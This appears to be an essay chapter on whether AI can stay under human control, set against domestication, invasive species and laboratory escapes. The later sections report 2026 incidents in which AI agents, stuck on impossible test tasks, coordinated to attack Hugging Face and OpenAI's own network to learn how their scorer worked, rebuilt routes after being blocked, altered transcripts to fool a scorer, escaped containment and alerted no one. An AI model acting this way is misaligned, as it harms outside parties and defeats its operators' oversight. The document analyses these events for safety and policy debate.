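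### Does training an AI resemble breeding?

People gained control over domestic animals because they were cleverer than the animals, could see and correct disobedience, and chose which ones reproduced. A cow can push against a gate, but she can't work out that she is stronger than the farmer, or pretend to be gentle until he has chosen which animals to breed. The NESS (2026), a blog by American sceptics, notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, but might build AI that is.

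In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI systems would favour selfish ones, as natural selection does among animals. Boudry and Friederich replied that the result depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also competed to reproduce, but people chose which ones bred and often preferred obedient dogs. Companies similarly decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, and they have good reason to drop a system that resists them.

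Breeders got docile animals from aggressive ancestors without understanding genes or brains, which is the strongest point in favour of comparing domestication to AI development. AI developers can also make finer changes than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a litter and hope that one of the pups is an improvement, whereas training improves a network step by step on examples that the developers chose.

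The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems compete without human control. They consider the second much more dangerous, but their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

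Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, the disaster will happen about ten times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders had the same problem for thousands of years, since they too could judge only the behavior they saw. That is true, but a dog with a hidden vicious streak could bite only the people near it, and its owner could then stop breeding from it. A company may be running thousands of copies of an AI system before anyone discovers a similar flaw.

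A fox also doesn't know that the hand reaching into its cage is a test. An AI system might understand how its developers select, and behave well only until they finish. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system with this understanding would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, whose argument requires evolution to produce the selfishness, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that unwanted goals could arise in training or as a means to other goals. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside in their paper. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

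He also argues that today's language models only appear to deceive, because they have no interests that deception could serve. But a developer checking whether a model is safe has to worry about anything that makes it behave better in tests than in use, whether or not it has interests.

The two sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws in other machines. Boudry thinks AI is still fully domesticated but supports a ban on releasing systems that replicate themselves. If some did get loose, he expects people would need tame AI systems to hunt them down.

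## What happens when organisms escape or are released?

Farmers control their animals largely by deciding which ones breed. They lose that power over any organism that can feed and multiply without them. This has happened thousands of times, sometimes by accident and often because somebody released the organism on purpose.

A toad pursues goals in a modest sense. It stalks insects, looks for water when its skin dries out, and will walk round a fence to reach a worm on the other side. The spread of toads across Australia is the combined effect of a great many toads looking for food and mates, none of which is trying to colonise the continent. A virus doesn't pursue goals even in this modest sense. It is inert outside a cell, and inside one, the cell's machinery copies it. Some copies differ slightly, and those that spread best become common, so a population of viruses can change as if it were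 searching for a way round people's defences. But evolution has no foresight, so unlike a planner, it can't accept a loss now in return for a later gain.

### Invasive species

Ecologists call a species "alien" where people have brought it from somewhere else, and "invasive" if it then spreads and does harm. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, a worldwide assessment for the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 established alien species, with evidence of harm from over 3,500. They put the cost in 2019 at more than $423 billion, which they consider a gross underestimate. Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded animal and plant extinctions, and were the only known cause of 16%.

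By these figures, about one established alien species in ten has done documented harm. The true share is probably higher, because researchers have not studied every species and some begin to spread only long after they arrive. It is also hard to predict from a species' effects in one place what it will do in another. The sea walnut, which looks like a jellyfish, helped destroy the Black Sea's anchovy stocks, but it hasn't done the same in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

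### Toads and bees

In the 1930s, sugar growers in Queensland wanted an animal that would eat the beetles whose larvae were destroying the roots of their cane. Growers in Puerto Rico had already imported cane toads, which are large, poisonous and native to Central and South America. In 1932 people took 150 toads from Puerto Rico to Hawaii, and in 1935 they shipped 101 descendants of those toads to Australia. They released thousands of the offspring along the Queensland coast, according to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*.

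The toads did not control the beetles. Adult beetles feed high on the cane, where a toad can't reach them, and the larvae live underground. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government stopped releases for a time but relented in 1936. A permanent ban might not have helped much, since toads were already breeding in the wild and a female can lay up to 30,000 eggs at once.

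At first the cane toads advanced by about 10 km a year. *Differences in morphology and in composition and release of parotoid gland secretion* reports that they have since reached speeds of up to 55 km a year. This is partly because the fastest toads in each generation reach the front first and breed with each other there, so their offspring tend to be even faster. The toads' skin also changed during the invasion in how readily it gains and loses water (*Skin resistance to water gain and loss has changed in cane toads*).

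Many Australian predators that bite a cane toad die of its poison. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, counted two species of giant monitor lizard at 45 sites across the toads' range. One species had collapsed when the toads arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most sites, though toads had lived at some of them for up to 80 years. The other was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had more kinds of food available.

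The Africanized honeybee escaped because containment failed. Brazil's government had asked the geneticist Warwick Kerr for a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon* describes what followed. In 1956 Kerr brought 36 queens from Africa to a research station in the state of São Paulo and crossed them with European bees by artificial insemination. His team kept the remaining 29 colonies in hives fitted with queen excluders, grids that worker bees can pass through but the larger queen can't. A swarm can't found a new colony without a queen. In October 1957 a local beekeeper noticed the grids and removed them, and 26 queens left with small swarms.

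European honeybees had lived in Brazil for over a century without spreading far from where people put them. Africanized hybrids reached southern Mexico in 1986 and Texas in 1990, and they now live from the central United States to northern Argentina (*Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions*). They breed faster than European bees, swarm more often and nest in a wider range of places. They are also much more aggressive. According to *Massive envenomations by bees in French Guiana*, up to half of the bees in a disturbed hive may attack, compared with about a tenth in a European hive, and Venezuela recorded over 400 deaths in 15 years.

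Still, the bees have been useful. As *Natural selection, selective breeding, and the evolution of resistance of honeybees* explains, they survive the *Varroa* mite without treatment, whereas European colonies often die of it. Many Brazilian beekeepers learned to handle the hybrids and now prefer them. Kerr's project gave Brazil a hardier tropical bee, but nobody could control where else it spread.

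### How often do releases go well?

Biological control, the use of one living thing against another, has a much better record than the toads and the bees suggest. Those two cases are well known because they went wrong. In 1888 Californian citrus growers were losing their trees to an insect called the cottony cushion scale, and an Australian ladybird brought it under control. Since then people have released more than 2,000 kinds of natural enemy against about 400 invasive species. These releases have partly or fully controlled 226 insects and 57 weeds, and only ten cases turned out badly, according to *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses*.

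These figures imply success against about 70% of the target species. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* gives failure rates of 74% for natural enemies used against insects and similar pests, and 62% for those used against weeds. Both can be true because people often try several enemies against the same pest, and only one has to work. Most of the failures were also harmless. Of 387 foreign species that people introduced to Latin America to control pests, only 128 became established and 57 noticeably reduced a pest. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* found no report that any of the 128 had harmed other species, although few people checked for such harm for much of the last century.

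Biological control mostly works because of choices people make before the release. A good control agent eats one pest and little else, and scientists now test its diet in quarantine first. The cane toad, by contrast, eats almost anything that fits in its mouth. Once released, the ladybird is hardly easier to control than the toad. Biological control is therefore better evidence for step 5 of the argument from past technologies, the claim that things turn out well, than for step 2, which requires that people can stop or correct what they started.

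People can sometimes remove an invasive species completely. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands, nearly all of them against mammals such as rats, goats and cats. The success rate was 88%, or 82% on islands where people live. But this leaves out 167 cases in which the animals came back. Counting those as failures lowers the overall rate to 78%, and it would probably be lower still if people reported their failures more fully. The islands were also mostly tiny, and half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of about 10 hectares or less.

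On continents people have had much less success, and Roy and colleagues report that most attempts in the sea have failed.

### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence that people can defeat an organism already almost everywhere. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign, 10 to 15 million people caught it in 44 countries, according to *Smallpox eradication*. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO commemorates smallpox eradication* (2020) reports that it has saved well over $1 billion a year since 1980.

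The plan against smallpox was at first to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population. This had worked in richer countries but not in the worst-affected ones. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox*, recalls that health workers in India and in West and Central Africa had given more vaccinations than there were people, but smallpox was still widespread because much of the vaccine was useless. In 1967, at most a tenth of the vaccine in the affected countries met WHO standards.

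Better vaccines and a new strategy helped. Health workers searched village by village for people with the rash, isolated each patient under 24-hour guard, and vaccinated the patient's contacts and everyone living within 5 km. At one point, 150,000 people were searching in the Indian subcontinent.

Smallpox could be eradicated because everyone could recognise the rash, there were no silent carriers, and the virus lived only in humans, so animals could not reintroduce it once people stopped passing it on. It also changed too slowly to make the vaccine ineffective. Few other diseases are so well suited to eradication, and smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated.

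### Birmingham, 1978

By the summer of 1978, smallpox survived only in laboratories. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She fell ill on 11 August. One doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and another mistook her rash for a reaction to it. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, dates the diagnosis to 24 August, 13 days after her first symptoms. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and the head of the laboratory killed himself while in quarantine.

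Nobody knows how the virus reached her. Shooter's inquiry favoured the idea that it had drifted up through a duct, but expert witnesses disputed this when the university stood trial over safety, and the court dismissed the case. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book by the microbiologist Mark Pallen, reports a suggestion that she had walked into one of the smallpox rooms.

There had been warnings. In 1966 a photographer in the same department was probably the first case in an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox that infected 73 people. In 1973 two people died after the virus escaped from a laboratory in London. The 1978 outbreak stopped at two cases because health officials already had an effective vaccine and quickly traced, isolated and vaccinated the people Parker had met.

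### Counting laboratory escapes

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) found reports of 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 cases of pathogens escaping containment. The worst escape began in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which had used expired disinfectant. It infected 10,528 people with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes long fevers and joint pain. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within nine months in 2003 and 2004, after doctors had ended the original epidemic. The Beijing escape caused 11 cases.

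Later searches found more laboratory incidents. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covered a much longer period and included people who were exposed without falling ill. It found 1,126 incidents, with 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of at least five cases.

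That is about nine incidents a year for the whole world, which can't be close to the real number. Canada, which requires laboratories to report such exposures, confirmed 71 in 2024 alone (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). Few countries have a similar rule (Chatham House, *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*). Most of Canada's incidents were probably minor, so the worldwide counts may be more accurate for deaths than for accidents. But governments have hidden deaths as well. At least 66 people died in 1979 when anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed bad meat for over a decade.

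Sometimes nobody can establish whether an organism escaped. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to spread in China and the Soviet Union, and then around the world. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to it before. Influenza normally mutates constantly, but this virus was almost identical to samples from around 1950, so it had probably been kept frozen since then. It may have leaked from a laboratory, though some researchers think it more likely that someone tested a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough. Chinese and Soviet laboratories denied working with the strain, and nobody has proved either explanation. Its descendants infected people every year or two until 2009. Scientists are still arguing about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident or with an infected animal.

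### When the target adapts

The smallpox vaccine worked as well in 1977 as it had in 1967. But antibiotics become less effective with use, because they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other bacterial species. At one London hospital, the share of *Staphylococcus* infections that resisted penicillin rose from about 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Methicillin, a drug designed to overcome that resistance, reached British hospitals around 1960, and within about a year doctors had found bacteria that resisted it.

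The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimates that drug resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million. The project expects resistance to cause 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. According to the WHO, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics.

Doctors can slow this process by using several drugs together. Suppose a patient's lungs contain 100 million tuberculosis bacteria, of which one in a million resists the drug isoniazid and one in 100 million resists rifampicin. Isoniazid alone will leave about 100 survivors. Once those have multiplied back to 100 million, about one of them will also resist rifampicin, so switching to that drug will fail too. If the patient takes both drugs from the start, the chance that even one bacterium resists both is about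 one in a million. But many patients miss doses or get the wrong drugs, and about 400,000 people a year develop tuberculosis that resists rifampicin.

The myxoma virus and the rabbits it infected both adapted after the virus was released. Australian scientists released it in 1950 to kill rabbits, another invasive species. Mosquitoes carried it across the south-east of the country. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years most of the virus in the wild belonged to milder strains that killed roughly 70% to 95%. These strains spread further because infected rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus.

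The rabbits also became more resistant. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues caught young wild rabbits after successive epidemics and infected them all with the same laboratory strain. It killed about 90% of rabbits from a population that had never been exposed to the disease, but only about a quarter of those whose ancestors had been through seven epidemics. Some later strains of the virus became more lethal again. Rabbit numbers have never returned to their 1950 level, so the release partly succeeded, but scientists have had to keep looking for new viruses. One of these escaped in 1995 from a quarantined trial on an island off South Australia, probably carried by flies, before the government had decided whether to release it.

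People also took the myxoma virus to places its original users never intended. In 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits with it to rid his walled estate of rabbits. Within about two years the virus had killed most of the wild rabbits in France and crossed to Britain.

### What predicts lost control

An escape is much easier to contain if the organism can't keep reproducing outside. The Lanzhou leak infected about a thousand times as many people as the SARS leak in Beijing, but *Brucella* hardly ever passes from one person to another, so new infections stopped soon after the leak did. SARS could have kept spreading from 11 people if officials had not found them. Computer worms are hard for their makers to contain for the same reason, because they keep copying themselves after release.

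Late detection matters because organisms, like copies of the Slammer worm, can multiply many times over before anyone responds. Hunters might find a few hundred animals on a small island, but nobody has cleared toads from a continent. People eradicated smallpox despite starting late because every new case was visible and the vaccine kept working. Resistant bacteria are harder to control because many people carry them without symptoms and each new drug favours the strains that survive it.

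These are mostly well-known cases rather than a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an escape is to end badly. Most alien species reproduce outside anyone's custody and do no known harm. But the cases do show that an organism needn't be clever to get out of control. People can usually get rid of rats on small islands, though rats are among the cleverest animals here, but they are losing ground to bacteria, which have no brains. Similarly, even if an AI system isn't clever enough to outwit its operators, they might not be able to get rid of it once copies were running on other people's computers.

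## Have AI agents stayed under human direction so far?

More than a billion people use AI, and when it does harm, the cause is usually error or misuse. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, though they could have checked the citations. In early 2024 fraudsters faked a video call with senior colleagues to get a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup to send them about $25 million. The software worked as the fraudsters intended. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes the problems caused by AI as widespread and multiplying, but finds no "digital demon that kills us all" among them.

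Most of this huge sample shouldn't count in favour of step 4 of the argument from past technologies, the claim that advanced AI will stay under human direction. A chatbot that only answers questions has little chance to escape anyone's control, so its good behaviour is hardly a test. Agents are a better test because they can act. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. He got the data back. For a while, most publicly known agent failures were on about that scale.

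### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. Many found one another instead, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

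Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. The paper reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

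The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, first alone and then together. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check that, and most of the agents already had the right answer, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

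In written reasoning that the investigators could read, agents often noted that attacking an outside company went beyond their task, and then carried on. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) quotes one agent that gave as its reasons that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. Some agents refused and called the attack unethical, but the investigators found none that alerted OpenAI's staff and only a handful that considered doing so.

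The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes the immediate consequences as limited but notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had much worse consequences.

The attack faded from 12 July, a week before OpenAI noticed it, largely because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs. Others attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems, which it had reported to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to discover the next day that the agents were the company's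 own, and OpenAI made this public on 21 July. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add that OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and found one last version still running on 29 July.

OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time if it had understood what the agents were doing, as Knight Capital could have disconnected its trading software. But the agents ran for eleven days before OpenAI understood, so OpenAI lost control, as Knight had. Hugging Face was in a worse position because it could not switch the agents off.

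### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack and delayed its largest training runs. During the July test, OpenAI was not running the software it uses elsewhere to monitor agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It now requires that monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

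In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Hugging Face was only part of the reason. OpenAI had also decided that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy required it to pause.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got onto the live internet again and reached a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the argument it relied on for running the model, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. OpenAI stopped that run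 and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, describes stronger containment and says the company used its strongest models to look for holes in it.

The known harm was much smaller in September than in July, which is some evidence that OpenAI had learned. But an agent got out of a restricted environment again within two months, after a pause partly meant to improve security.

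### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found four incidents in which Claude got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An agent that attacks a real system because it was misinformed about its environment is different from one that writes that an attack is out of bounds and then joins it. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were a result of the misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked back that statement, according to a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

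Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of Claude at work and found nothing else as serious as these four incidents, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. But the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for a closer look, mostly for signs that Claude might have reached the internet. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. The higher rate is more relevant for judging control, because an agent without access can't reach the internet however it is disposed to behave. That rate rests on only three incidents, though, all from tests built by the same outside partner.

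### Disobedient agents or careless companies?

Many safety researchers see the July attack as the kind of event they had warned about, in which agents pursue an objective against their operators' wishes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what we should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack is a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one.

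The strongest evidence for this view comes from just before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI's security team discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. The team closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe an earlier message board. By 8 July the agents had found new routes and set up another board. They changed their actions when they met an obstacle, as a goal-directed system does, without anyone having to rewrite them, whereas Conficker got round its defenders only when its makers rewrote it.

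The agents had a small goal, which was to pass a test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI found that attempts to get round the rules had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded these attempts. Some agents then set aside their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might help the group, though nobody had to program them to want power. This is much what we would expect from Omohundro's argument about useful intermediate goals.

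The agents did less to keep themselves running than we would expect from some versions of that argument. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, as long as the other agents would learn something about the scorer. This fits the earlier calculation about shutdown. An agent with an impossible task loses almost nothing by being cut off, because it has almost no chance of success either way.

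Security practitioners tend to blame neglected precautions instead. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the sealed-off environments used for such tests are notoriously insecure, and that this one wasn't truly sealed. She used to audit systems for nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet.

OpenAI's own findings strongly support this view. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the tendency to break into systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring by studying this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one. Some of the weaknesses the agents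 used were also unknown until the agents found them, so no checklist of standard precautions would have fixed them.

The two readings explain different things. Poor security explains why the agents got so far, but not why they were trying. Their training and their impossible tasks explain that.

Some critics dislike talk of AI agents as burglars. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's hugely popular account of the incident described secret AI civilisations rising and falling, and agents growing giddy with excitement and dying for one another. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading in a post that Marcus (2026) reprinted with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth wrote that agents are software without experiences and can't die because they were never alive. He worries that such language distracts people from OpenAI's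 lax containment, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

A system can be goal-directed without feeling anything, so the question of control doesn't depend on whether AI systems can have experiences, which people still debate. Seth goes too far when he compares the agents to water finding its way down a slope, because the agents, unlike water, can respond to information. If somebody had told them that the scorer ignored how they got their answers, most would probably have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. His warning about motives is sound, however, since the reasoning a model writes down does not always accurately reflect what caused its behaviour.

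Other critics think that calling agents "rogue" understates companies' responsibility. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with the decisions of OpenAI's managers. On 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but did not shut anything down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the test could continue. After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing two days later. De Havilland had made a similar mistake with the Comet, returning it to service after fixing every fault it could think of. OpenAI's last run ended 64 days after the first warning.

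Several American authorities, including the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee, have opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues are right that the agents' behaviour does not excuse OpenAI's. They also say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, which is true in the sense that staff could have ended the runs on 26 May. OpenAI may be liable, and its safeguards may be the first thing to fix, but the agents' behaviour is still evidence about what kind of system this was.

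### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will stay under control. Their argument in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute depended on companies using ordinary safeguards such as restricted access and monitoring. After the incidents, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident companies would take basic precautions (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

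They admit two other mistakes. They had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a model. This matters for their argument about slow adoption, because agents in a laboratory can attack outsiders before any customer has adopted them. They had also underrated how uneven AI progress is. A model can be mediocre at many jobs and very good at one, and they hadn't expected such quick progress in cybersecurity.

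They still prefer control to alignment. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that an extra dollar spent on control is likely to do more good than one spent on alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. But they sound less relaxed than in their earlier guide, which said that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. They now call it an unsolved problem and expect control to keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest enough. They are cautiously optimistic that this will happen.

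They also think the incidents support the continuity hypothesis, roughly that AI's abilities and dangers grow gradually enough for people to see trouble coming. The "rogue" behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was fairly small, and they credit safety campaigners with keeping up the pressure. If things go on like this, people will learn something from each failure before the next, larger one.

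This is a reasonable reading of July, and aviation became safe this way, but it is weaker as a general rule. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI's alert, so the public's first warning came from outsiders. The agents were bad at hiding partly because they weren't hiding from people. Investigators found altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but wherever they could identify a motive, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer.

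There is also a selection effect, because the record includes only failures that somebody noticed and would leave out agents that hid well. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026 that the company found only in August, even though that agent may not have been hiding. On 20 July, before disclosing its part in the attack, OpenAI announced in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal use of another model because of new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

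Unlike airlines, AI companies don't have to report most of their near misses. Booth found that new laws in California and New York require them to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack didn't meet that threshold. The outside investigation of the attack was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look mainly at a single week. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and the AI sometimes missed things or made confident errors.

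### Why the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models. A blogger's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part for METR in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July.

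The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Their review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

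The reason matters because the chance of a disaster depends on both how likely a system is to attempt something disastrous and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose a model makes such an attempt at one opportunity in 1,000, but is so limited that only one attempt in 100,000 works. That gives one disaster per 100 million opportunities. A second model that makes an attempt only once in 100 million opportunities, but always succeeds, would cause disasters at the same rate. Both would probably have the same spotless record for a long time.

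Now suppose that each company releases a more capable successor with the same tendencies, and that at least one attempt in ten succeeds. The first company's model will cause a disaster about once in 10,000 opportunities, 10,000 times as often as before. The second company's risk won't change. Someone who knew only that the earlier models had caused no disasters could not have told the companies apart.

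If METR is right, the current record resembles the first company's more than the second's, though nobody knows the real numbers. A safety record that depends on systems being weak is a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave. The incidents of 2026 are therefore more informative than the billions of harmless conversations, because they are evidence of how often agents try to act outside human direction when they have the chance. Agents clearly did so sometimes, at least in security tests, where the companies had asked for hacking and removed many of the usual protections.

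In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026), METR based part of its confidence in the model Claude Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. The overlooked break-in of January involved an early version of that model. It happened in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but nobody assessing the model's record in February knew about it.

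Direct study of the agents gave a better forecast. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an early-2026 assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. A few months later, agents at OpenAI did something very similar.

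Greater ability won't necessarily bring disaster. Companies may train models that attempt harmful actions less often, and better monitoring may stop more of the attempts. The worst outcomes may also remain very hard to achieve. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes the incidents seriously but doubts that they foreshadow a violent overthrow of governments. As an army company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. Armies also replace their equipment slowly, and American nuclear forces were still using 8-inch floppy disks in 2019.

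Cotra has described a different route, in which AI companies hand more and more of their work to agents until a rogue group of those agents controls how a company builds its next systems, and armies come to depend on those systems. Steckler's evidence is good for today's armies but less useful for assessing Cotra's scenario, which depends on what companies and governments later choose to hand over.

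The limits that kept the risk low are already loosening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models get larger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, so a low rating for the July models can't be assumed to hold for their successors.

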